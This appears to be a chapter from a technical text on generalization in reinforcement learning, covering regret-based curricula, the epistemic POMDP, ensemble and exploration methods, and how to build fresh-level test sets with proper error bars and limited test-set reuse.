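|---|---|---|---|
| A cue that varies between levels, such as the clouds in Sonic | Helps | Little help | Can help |
| A cue that holds in every level, such as the coin's place | No help | No help | Needed |
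| A rare hazard that the sample lacks | Helps | No help | Helps if the hazard is more common in them |
| States that the agent avoids | Helps if new levels lead it there | Helps | Helps if new levels lead it there |

If distinguishing levels exist but are rare, the training program can try to find them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the agent earns there:

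$$G(\pi,\ell) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi',\ell) - R(\pi,\ell) .$$

If a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, a mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is in a side passage. If the cheese is in a side passage in 1% of mazes, this mouse loses an average of only 0.01 reward per maze in ordinary training. A program that picks the levels with the highest regret would train the mouse almost entirely on those mazes until it learned to go to the cheese.

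If the screen shows which level the agent is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and its expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of these levels. For small $\varepsilon$, the corner policy's worst-case regret is too high to meet this condition, however rare the side passages are.

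In practice, the result depends on finding the levels and measuring the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three small games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from zero to 10%, with 100% as a comparison. When they drew levels at random, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the wrong goal was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general rule. When they chose levels by regret instead, the mouse in the first game learned the true goal at 1%, and with some methods at lower shares.

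The most capable version also created new levels by making small random changes to high-regret ones, and it calculated the best possible return exactly. It succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. Exact calculation is possible only in simple games. A more realistic program uses the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as an estimate of the best possible return. If the agent has never found the reward in that level, the estimated regret is too low, and the program may skip a level that would have been instructive.

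In the third game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. Most training levels had many chests and few keys, so collecting keys was a good substitute for the true goal. Choosing levels by estimated regret and randomly changing them did worse here than drawing levels at random.

When no training level distinguished the right behaviour from the wrong one, the methods had no useful level to select. They could succeed only if the random changes to levels could move the cheese out of the corner, which requires a program that can vary the cheese's position. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels. If a designer never considered coins in the middle of a level, the reward for collecting one there may be wrong or missing.

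Later work tries to search more efficiently. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, arrange levels in a graph from easier to harder, for instance by adding one obstacle at a time. Their program first follows random paths through the graph, then concentrates on regions where estimated regret is high and trains on several continuations from each. In grid mazes and a simulated two-legged walker, agents trained this way generalized better than those trained with earlier regret-based methods. The method could break a tie between behaviours only if some path in the graph leads to a level that distinguishes them, so a graph that varies obstacles but never moves the coin would not solve the CoinRun problem.

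*CoinRun* describes a method for training an agent on new levels in which nobody has assigned rewards. Its agent first trained with the coin on the right, then continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward. This agent turned back to get the coin, while the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of a level.

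## Why an unfamiliar level calls for a different kind of policy

An agent that has mastered its training levels knows where each move leads. On a fresh level it has to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the best policy for an agent that may be wrong often differs from the best policy for one that knows the answer. Training on a fixed set of levels produces an agent that acts as if it knows where each move leads, even on a fresh level.

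### Two buttons and ten tries

Suppose each level shows a closed door, two buttons and a pattern on the wall that determines which button opens the door. The agent has ten tries and loses 1 point for each wrong press, and the episode ends when the door opens. In training, the agent has memorised the right button for every pattern, so it opens the door on the first try. On a fresh level the pattern is new, and the agent's top choice is right 60% of the time.

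An agent that always presses its favourite button either opens the door immediately or presses the wrong button ten times, so it loses $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ points on average. An agent that presses at random loses $\frac12+\frac14+\dots+\frac1{1024}\approx 1$ point on average. An agent that starts with its favourite and switches after a failure presses the wrong button at most once, and loses 0.4 points on average.

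| Policy | Return on training levels | Return on fresh levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always press the favourite | 0 | −4 |
| Press at random | −1 | −1 |
| Press the favourite, switch after a failure | 0 | −0.4 |

The trained policy's first guess is better than chance, but it loses four times as much as random pressing because it repeats that guess when it is wrong. With one try, the policy would lose 0.4 points and random pressing 0.5. With two tries, the policy would lose more than random pressing, at 0.8 points against 0.75. With ten tries, its guess would have to be right more than 90% of the time to beat random pressing.

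Training gives the agent no reason to learn to switch, because the first press never fails on familiar levels. It also discourages random pressing, which loses a point on those levels. Sampling moves from the policy's probabilities helps little once one move has a probability close to 1. An agent that presses its most likely choice with 95% probability at every try still loses about 3.1 points on fresh levels.

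### A visible level with unknown consequences

The standard model of a fully visible game is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, in which the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. In an MDP, some policy that ignores the past and never randomises is at least as good as any other. If a button was the best choice a moment ago and the state has not changed, it is still the best choice. Standard training methods search for such a policy.

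A finite set of training data $D$ is compatible with many versions of the game. They all agree on the training levels but differ elsewhere, so the new pattern may stand for the left button in one version and the right button in another. Let $P(M\mid D)$ be the probability that version $M$ is the true one, given the training data, and let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that version. The return to expect at test time is then

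$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi)=\sum_{M} P(M\mid D)\,J_M(\pi).$$

For a single fresh level, this is the average return over all versions of that level that fit the training data. Always pressing the favourite gives an average return of $0.6\times 0+0.4\times(-10)=-4$.

The same formula describes a game with a hidden element. At the start of each episode, a version $M$ is drawn at random and stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent doesn't know which version it is in, so it faces a partially observable decision problem, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the *epistemic POMDP*, because the hidden part comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge. They emphasise that the level itself stays visible. The agent can see the pattern, but it doesn't know which button the pattern stands for.

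In a POMDP, the best policy generally needs memory, since earlier outcomes are evidence about the hidden part of the state. The best policy without memory may have to randomise. Both facts were well known before Ghosh and colleagues applied them to the difference between training and test levels.

The central result, that performance in the epistemic POMDP equals expected performance at test time, follows directly from the definitions. It requires the right prior, meaning the right probabilities assigned to the versions before training. Nobody can calculate $P(M\mid D)$ exactly for a game played from images, so in practice the formula is a guide to what kind of policy to look for.

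It also implies that the problem should fade as the training set grows. If one policy is best in every remaining version, the agent can follow it without knowing which version is true. This fits the Procgen results, where closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

When an agent has trained on few levels, uncertainty about new ones can favour a strategy that is never the best in training. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But peeking is better in a new zoo if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly.

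Later work applies the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of past play. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats situations that the record barely covers as the source of uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds on the same framework and distinguishes it from meta-learning. Meta-learning trains an agent to adapt to many tasks that actually exist, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes one true environment that the agent does not fully know.

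### Guessing the label of a picture

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument on a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and sees the same picture again. The episode ends after a correct guess or 20 guesses. They trained an agent with DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

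The agent either named a new picture correctly on the first try or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. The researchers compared it with two variants. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the next most likely label after each mistake. All three performed equally well in training, but both variants did better on new pictures.

If an agent's first guess is right for 80% of new pictures, repeating that guess after a mistake loses $0.2\times20=4$ points on average. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces the loss to about 1.8, and ruling out labels already tried reduces it to 1 or less. Guessing at random from the start would lose about 7.9 points, so the agent that repeats its guess still does much better than chance. It would do worse than chance only if its first guess were right less than about 60% of the time. With two buttons the threshold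 was 90%, because a random player finds the right one of two buttons much sooner than the right one of ten labels.

The same kind of failure can occur in a maze. Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, a blog post about the paper, describes an agent that walks into a wall or doubles back. The screen then looks as it did before, so an agent without memory repeats the move and never reaches the goal.

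### When memory can replace randomness

Ghosh and colleagues derived the best policy without memory for the guessing game. If a policy chooses the correct label with probability $q$ each time, it makes $(1-q)/q$ wrong guesses on average before it succeeds. Averaging this over the possible labels $y$, whose probabilities are $p_y$, and minimising the result gives

$$q_y \propto \sqrt{p_y}.$$

For the two buttons, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent should press the more likely button about 55% of the time. It then loses 0.98 points, hardly less than the random player. Remembering a single failure reduces the loss to 0.4. Memory makes randomness unnecessary here because each failure lets the agent rule out an option.

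An agent without memory needs to act randomly in some states but not in others. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a branching path on which the agent repeatedly chooses left or right. The reward is at either the far left end or the far right end, with equal probability, and the agent starts again after reaching a wrong end. With ten choices, the best policy without memory picks a direction at random at the first fork and then sticks to it, which succeeds in half of all attempts. If the agent also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later fork, its chance falls to $\frac12\times0.9^9\approx19\%$. Choosing at random everywhere succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A training method that rewards randomness in every state, as PPO's entropy bonus does, can therefore be a poor substitute for randomising only when the agent is uncertain.

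Memory alone isn't enough either, because ordinary training may teach an agent to use it to recognise the training levels. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes, showing it only its own position. It learned to solve 85% of them. By bumping into walls, it could work out which training maze it was in and then follow the route it had memorised. In new mazes it did no better than a random policy. In the ordinary Maze game, PPO scored 5.4 on held-out levels with memory and 5.6 without it. An agent has to experience uncertainty during training to learn to recover from mistakes.

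### LEEP, an ensemble that randomises when it disagrees

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), creates such uncertainty by training four policies on different samples of the training levels. It draws each sample with replacement, so some levels appear several times and others not at all. A level missing from one policy's sample is unfamiliar to that policy. The differences between the four policies represent the different versions of the game that fit the data.

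The agent combines the policies by taking, for every move, the highest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}.$$

If all four policies give "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, so does the combined policy. If one gives "left" 0.9 and another gives "right" 0.9, the combined policy chooses each direction half of the time. It therefore favors a move strongly when the policies agree on it and chooses randomly when they conflict. Training also penalizes each policy for differing from the combined one, which discourages moves that work only in that policy's own sample of levels.

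The researchers trained LEEP and PPO on 200 levels of four Procgen games with large generalization gaps. LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on held-out levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. The gap between training and held-out scores was smaller for LEEP in all four games. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's held-out score fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's did not.

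Part of the improvement came from using several policies. Four policies without the penalty beat PPO on Maze, but by less than LEEP did. Averaging the probabilities instead of taking the highest one also gave a lower score than LEEP.

The advantage did not extend to most other games. When Zisselman and colleagues compared the methods on all sixteen games after 25 million steps, LEEP had a higher held-out score than PPO in only three. In Miner, where the agent digs for diamonds, LEEP scored 1.1 against PPO's 7.8. Its training score there was only 1.9, so it had failed to learn even the training levels. One likely reason is that LEEP divides its training steps among four policies, while PPO uses the same number to train one. With 50 million steps, LEEP overtook PPO on Dodgeball, by 4.6 to 3.7, but it still scored only 0.8 on Miner.

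### Exploring more during training

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty before the test by learning more about the training levels. In the small grid described earlier, agents that explored more found their way from a new starting corner. Jiang and colleagues extended this idea to Procgen with EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble).

The method has to separate two kinds of uncertainty. A move may lead to different returns because of chance, or because the screen doesn't reveal which level the agent is in, and trying it again will not change that. The agent may also be uncertain because it has rarely tried the move, which more experience can fix. EDE's network has several output heads, and each predicts a whole range of possible returns. If all the heads predict that a move yields 0 or 10 with equal probability, the outcome is uncertain but the agent has little left to learn. If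 one head predicts 2 and another 8, the agent needs more experience. EDE chooses the move with the largest

$$Q(s,a)+\varphi\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ measures the disagreement between heads and $\varphi$ sets how much the agent explores. Several copies of the agent play at once with different values of $\varphi$, so that some keep exploring after others have settled on a good route.

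Across Procgen, EDE's median score on held-out levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it is based on. Exploring in response to both kinds of uncertainty together was harmful. Two methods that did this scored lower than plain DQN, although they had worked well on Atari.

These scores do not show how much of the gain comes from better generalization. Jiang and colleagues point out that exploration can also help an agent learn its training levels faster, and this alone can raise the held-out score. In Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the same agent with its original exploration method. Crafter has no fixed set of training levels to overfit, so this gain reflects more efficient learning.

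*Explore-Go* offers another explanation for the gains. A neural network may represent two similar positions in almost the same way even if the agent cannot get from one to the other. Exploring one can then improve play in the other, so part of the benefit may come from better features rather than better knowledge of particular places.

### Exploring in the fresh level

Some uncertainty about a fresh level will remain no matter how well an agent explores its training levels. Zisselman and colleagues therefore built an agent that explores during the test. Their method, ExpGen, is based on the finding that a policy trained to explore overfits much less than one trained to reach the goal.

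Zisselman and colleagues trained an exploration policy without the game's rewards. They rewarded it more for reaching screens that differed from those it had already seen in the episode. In mazes, it learned to visit every reachable place and avoid the cheese, which would end the episode. With 200 training mazes, its exploration score was only 1.7% lower on new mazes than on training mazes, while the drop for a policy trained on the game's rewards was 38.8%. In a separate comparison of settings, the exploration policy's drop ranged from 7.7% to 19.7%, still well below 38.8%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits less because it contains no information about where the rewards were, but they don't offer a full explanation.

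ExpGen combines this exploration policy with ten networks trained on the game's rewards. If enough of the ten choose the same move, the agent makes it. Otherwise the agent follows the exploration policy for a few steps, which may take it to a place where enough networks choose the same move again. The number of steps is random, so that the agent doesn't keep moving back and forth between two places.

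This agent found the cheese in 83% of new Maze levels after training on 200. Replacing the exploration policy with random moves lowered the held-out score from 8.2 to 6.2. Random moves can free an agent from a loop but often lead it back to where it started, while the exploration policy takes it somewhere new.

### How much of the gap the argument explains

Zisselman and colleagues' scores, shown in the table for six games with 200 training levels, allow a rough estimate. IDAAC is the final version of Raileanu and Fergus's method of separating the policy and value networks. It is designed to reduce memorising and does not explore at test time.

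| Game | PPO, training | PPO, held out | LEEP, held out | ExpGen, held out | IDAAC, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Jumper | 8.6 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |

On Maze, PPO scores 3.5 points lower on held-out levels than on training levels. LEEP's held-out score is 1.0 point higher than PPO's, or 29% of that gap, and ExpGen's is 2.7 points higher, or 77%. ExpGen's improvement over PPO on held-out levels is 32% of PPO's gap on Jumper, 17% on Dodgeball and 6% on Miner. On Heist, ExpGen's held-out score exceeds PPO's training score, but ExpGen also learned the training levels much better than PPO did, so a percentage of PPO's gap would mean little.

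These figures measure what particular remedies recover. A better method might recover more, and some of the gain may come from using ten networks instead of one. The differences between games are still informative. In Maze and Heist, the right moves depend on the layout, so a policy cannot ignore what distinguishes one level from another. It has to interpret the new layout, and it needs a way to recover when it gets the layout wrong. IDAAC brought no improvement on Maze, but it did far better than either ensemble method on BigFish, probably because the colours and backgrounds there are irrelevant and a policy can learn to ignore them.

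ExpGen's settings are further evidence of this. For each game, the researchers chose how many of the ten networks had to agree on an action for the agent to take it instead of exploring. They required eight in Heist but only one in five games, including StarPilot and CoinRun. With only one required, there was always enough agreement, so the agent hardly explored in those games. The epistemic POMDP therefore seems to explain much of the gap in games where an agent gets stuck and can try again, and much less of it in other games.

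### When trying things out is dangerous

The two-button agent could recover because it lost only 1 point for a wrong press. Suppose instead that a wrong press loses 10 points and ends the episode. Pressing the favourite then loses 4 points on average, and pressing at random loses 5. Memory no longer helps, since there is no second try. If the agent can also walk away and lose only 1 point, it should, even though an agent that knew the right button would never do so.

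Ghosh and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general. In one of their examples, a move wins 1 point in most versions of the game but loses many points in the rest. If it loses 200 points in 1% of versions, a player who always makes the move loses about 1 point per step on average. Always making the move is the best policy in 99% of versions, yet a random player, who makes it half of the time, loses half as much.

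In another example, two versions are equally likely. One risky move wins 1 point in the first version and loses 2 in the second, and another risky move does the reverse. The best policy without memory makes neither move. An agent with memory could try one of them once, losing half a point on average, and then make the winning move for the rest of the episode. Whether this test is worthwhile depends on how many points a wrong move loses and how many steps remain to use the result.

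ExpGen's exploration policy gets more reward the longer an episode lasts, so it learns to avoid moves that end the episode. This gives the agent some protection against fatal mistakes, but none against damage that leaves the episode running or hazards missing from the training levels. Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding a second group of networks that estimate how good each move is, so that the agent can reject a move if the networks agree it is bad. This check would still depend on what the networks had learned about danger in training, and it might also reject safe moves, as the blocker in the lava grids possibly did.

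## How to build a test on fresh levels

An experimenter with a level generator can test an agent on fresh levels by setting some seeds aside before training starts. Setting them aside first matters because a level is no longer fresh once it has influenced the agent or any decision about the agent.

### From the split to the two scores

The experimenter first divides the seeds into three groups. In Maze, the agent might train on seeds 0 to 199, with seeds 10,000 to 10,499 as *validation levels* and seeds 20,000 to 20,999 as *test levels*. The experimenter uses the validation levels to make choices, such as the learning rate or when to stop training, and doesn't use the test levels until those choices are final. Only the test levels therefore count as held out. Zhang and colleagues noted in their study of continuous control that separating the seeds is the only way to separate training from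 test data in a simulator.

The agent then trains on the first group alone. Afterwards, the experimenter picks a checkpoint by its validation score and freezes everything in it that changes with experience, including the running averages some agents use to rescale their observations. The frozen agent's score on the test levels is the out-of-sample score.

The same frozen agent also replays the training levels, which gives the in-sample score. The average in the training log is a poor substitute because the agent was still changing and exploring during those runs. Both scores belong in the results, since a low test score alone could come from an agent that memorised its training levels or from one that learned nothing.

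Cobbe and colleagues simplify the split by drawing Procgen's test levels from the full range of seeds. With 500 training levels among four billion seeds, a test draw repeats a training level less than once in eight million times. They believe more than 99% of the levels are solvable but don't guarantee it, so even a perfect player might fail a few.

All the scores in a comparison must come from the same procedure. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe a comparison of two Atari methods, CURL and DER, that used different procedures. CURL's published score, which made it seem better than DER, came from a procedure that takes a maximum over several evaluations. When DER was scored the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

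### A test worker that never teaches

An experimenter can also track the score on new levels during training. Zhang and colleagues did this in their small mazes with a training method that runs many copies of the game at once. Each copy has a *worker*, a program that plays the game, calculates how the network's weights should change and sends the changes to a central server. The researchers added a test worker that repeatedly fetched the latest weights and played separate levels, but calculated no changes.

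This produces a second learning curve beside the usual one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it showed that a few agents with small training sets got worse on new levels as training continued. But an experimenter who stops training at the peak of this curve has used its levels to decide when to stop. The worker should therefore play the validation levels, so that the test levels are saved for the final measurement.

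### Why added noise is no substitute

A standard Atari game has no level seeds to split, so researchers tried to make the test differ from training by adding randomness. An algorithm called Brute showed why a change like this was necessary. According to Machado and colleagues, Brute keeps a tree of all the move sequences it has tried. In a game without chance, a single attempt shows exactly what a sequence leads to. Brute repeats the best sequence found so far and occasionally inserts a random move to look for a better one. It doesn't need to interpret the screen, because the same moves always produce the same pictures.

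Brute beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues later ran it on five games under a different protocol, with and without sticky actions, which repeat the previous move with a probability of 0.25. The table compares it with DQN:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
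| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Brute lost at least 60% of its score in every game, while DQN lost at most 11%. Sticky actions soon became a common default. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions usually lower the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still scores higher.

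Random starts are less effective against Brute. The experimenter can begin each episode with a random number of idle steps or with a position from a person's game. After that, the game is as predictable as before, so Brute can memorise a sequence for each start. In Freeway, idle steps have no effect. Replacing some moves with random ones disrupts memorised sequences but can be unfair to a good player. In Q\*bert, for example, a player loses a life if a random move sends it off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the player can usually cancel a move before it becomes fatal.

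Zhang and colleagues then tested whether such noise also reveals overfitting in neural networks. They trained agents without sticky actions or random starts, and added one or both only when the agents replayed their training levels. The scores stayed high, even for agents that did badly on new levels. With sticky actions, agents trained on 10 levels scored almost the same on their training levels as agents trained on 10,000, although the first group failed on new levels and the second played them perfectly. Varying the strength of the noise made little difference.

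A single unexpected move caused by noise can ruin Brute's fixed list of moves, but a network that has memorised its levels can recover from small disturbances. The noise changes what happens within a level but leaves the walls and objects where they were in training.

A noisy test can still reveal a narrow policy. One of Zhang and colleagues' agents, described earlier, got lost when it started from an unfamiliar place in a training maze. A low score under noise is therefore evidence of a problem, but a high score is only weak evidence that the agent will do well on new levels. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test sets even for games that are already random. Cobbe and colleagues consider sticky actions a superficial remedy because the agent still encounters nearly identical situations.

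### The error of a test score

A test on fresh levels gives an estimate, and its error depends on how many levels the agent plays. Suppose a frozen policy plays $L$ levels $m$ times each. The variance of its average score is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat J_{\text{out}}) \approx \frac{\sigma_b^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Lm} .$$

In the first term, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the policy's true average return $R(\pi,\ell)$ across levels. In the second, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the return between repeated episodes in the same level, averaged over levels. This variance comes from chance during play. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for language models, with questions in place of levels.

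Replaying the levels reduces only the second term. Suppose a game pays 0 or 10, and a policy always solves 30% of levels and always fails the rest. Its expected return is 3. The outcome in a given level never changes, so $\sigma_w^2=0$, and

$$\sigma_b^2 = 0.3\times(10-3)^2 + 0.7\times(0-3)^2 = 21 .$$

With 100 levels, the standard error is $\sqrt{21/100}\approx0.46$, and a 95% interval extends about 0.9 points to either side of the score. Replaying the same levels a hundred times doesn't change this. A second policy might instead solve every level with a probability of 30%. Its variance is also 21, but all of it comes from chance during play, so replaying helps:

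| Test | Episodes | Error if it always solves the same 30% | Error if it solves any level with 30% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 levels, once each | 100 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 levels, 100 times each | 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 levels, once each | 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

For a given number of episodes, playing each level once is at least as good as replaying fewer levels. Replays are useful when levels are scarce, or when the experimenter wants to know which of the two kinds of policy the agent has, since a single pass can't distinguish them.

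A common mistake is to treat all the replays as independent. In the second row, this would give an error of 0.046 for both policies, which is ten times too small for the first policy. Miller recommends averaging the replays of each level, then calculating the standard error from those $L$ averages. The same problem arises when levels are related, for instance if they share a layout and differ only in colour. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled Miller's standard error.

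Real agents can come close to the first policy. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The agent got full credit on 42 tasks in every run and never got it on six. Its average rate of full credit was 87.2%. By the formula, the standard error of that average as an estimate for similar tasks is about 4.6 percentage points, however similar the five runs' results are. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent's scores varied more between repeats, with a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. On that test's 87 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points with one attempt per task and 4.2 with five, and more attempts cannot bring it below 4.1.

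The gap between training and test scores also has sampling error. If an experimenter compared the 30% policy's scores on 200 "training" levels and 100 test levels, and the policy had never trained on any of them, the difference would average zero with a standard error of $\sqrt{21/200+21/100}\approx0.56$. A gap of half a point in this game is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. If two agents play the same test levels and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across levels, the variance of the difference between their average scores is half what it would be with separate levels.

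### Variation between training runs

The formula gives the error for one frozen network. A second run of the same training method may produce a better or worse network, so judging the method also means accounting for differences between runs. Each run has its own seed, separate from the seeds of the levels, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Even with the same seed, the hardware can process calculations in a different order and change the result.

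Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect by training five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. When the team repeatedly drew groups of that size from their 100 runs, the median score across games varied enough that it could reverse a comparison between two methods. They estimated that reliable medians would take 50 to 100 runs, more than most researchers can practically run.

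Agarwal and colleagues instead propose reporting an interval, calculated with a technique called the *stratified bootstrap*. Suppose a researcher has ten runs on each of Procgen's sixteen games. A program draws ten runs at random from the first game's ten, allowing repeats, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for every other game, calculates the overall score, and repeats all this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. They tested this on 200 runs of one method and found that the intervals were about right with ten or more runs but too narrow with three.

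They also recommend a different overall score, the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. A few extreme games can dominate an ordinary mean, while a median stays the same even if the agent scores zero in nearly half the games. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and has narrower confidence intervals than the median. They also plot the share of runs that score above each value, because no single number shows how the scores are distributed.

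These methods weakened several claims about Procgen. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the probability that a method reported as an improvement would beat its predecessor on a randomly chosen game. The probability was only 50 to 70% for several methods, and 40 to 50% for one.

The bootstrap only accounts for what differs between the runs. If all ten networks play the same 100 test levels, the interval leaves out the error that comes from the choice of levels. Drawing separate test levels for each run solves this, because the differences between levels then add to the spread of the scores. The interval still applies only to these sixteen games, since the program never draws new ones.

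Later guidance mostly agrees with these recommendations. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises using the bootstrap by default but checking how the scores are distributed. With few runs, a Student's t interval can be narrower if its assumptions hold. The 2026 textbook adds that researchers who compare many methods should widen their intervals to account for the number of comparisons.

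*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how much extra runs narrow the 95% interval around the mean score. With two runs, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side. This fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, and improved little after that. In two environments, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

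Small improvements need many more runs. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference of $\Delta$ is about

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} ,$$

for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* applies this kind of calculation to training language models, where the authors measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. An improvement of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, and one of 2 points takes 99. More test levels cannot replace these runs, because they only measure each network more precisely.

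### How a test set wears out

Choosing the best of several agents by test score inflates that score. Reusing the test can inflate it more if each new version of the agent depends on earlier results. For example, a designer might look at which test mazes the agent failed, adjust the agent and test it on the same mazes again. The agent gradually comes to suit those mazes, even though it never trains on them.

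Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with random data. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes. The labels were also random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half of the time on new examples. They kept the 500 attributes that best matched the labels in training, provided that the held-out examples confirmed each match, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples and about 50% on new ones. The held-out set was no longer a fair test because it had helped to choose the attributes.

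Ordinary research seems to wear out test sets much more slowly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell, but the models' ranking hardly changed, and newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. If overfitting to the old test images had caused the fall, the newer models would probably have lost more.

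Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and language models and compared settings chosen on the test set, which breaks the usual rule, with settings chosen on a validation set. Choosing on the test set raised the test score, but in 20 of the 24 cases they examined in detail, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On one image collection, both methods picked the same settings nearly half the time.

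One explanation is that a designer's choices carry little information about individual test examples. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had a language-model agent search for good ways to train other models, using scores from a validation set. A second agent, given only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), largely matched the first agent's results. Such a description is too short to record the peculiarities of thousands of examples. But when the first agent had direct access to the validation data and instructions to maximise its score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10% better on that data than on held-out data.

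The same reasoning suggests why training on 200 mazes overfits far more than choosing a learning rate on them, since millions of weights can store the routes and a single learning rate can't. Still, scores on 100 test levels are much noisier than scores on thousands of images, so even a few choices based on them can favor a setting that did well by luck. Seeing detailed results adds to the risk. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with programs that exploited the published scores. With feedback on separate tasks, the programs produced a false winner in 95% of trials, against 49% when they could see only new records in the overall score. The paper leaves open how often ordinary development has this effect.

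With a level generator, the designer can draw new test seeds whenever the old ones have influenced a decision. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for how many fresh levels this takes. A designer needs 1,520 per version, or 76,000 in total, to measure 50 successive versions to within half a point on Maze's ten-point scale, with 95% confidence that all 50 measurements are that accurate. Collecting that many labelled photographs would be expensive, but with a maze generator the designer needs only new seeds and the time to play the levels.

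Testing the frozen agent on new levels makes its score unbiased again, just as new training seeds do for a chosen setting. But it doesn't correct earlier choices that were influenced by luck on the old levels.

Some apparent improvements will be false even if every comparison uses fresh levels. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of false improvements. Two of them, selecting among several candidates and running many tests over many rounds, cause errors even with new data in every round. The third, adapting later candidates to earlier results on the same data, occurs only when data is reused.

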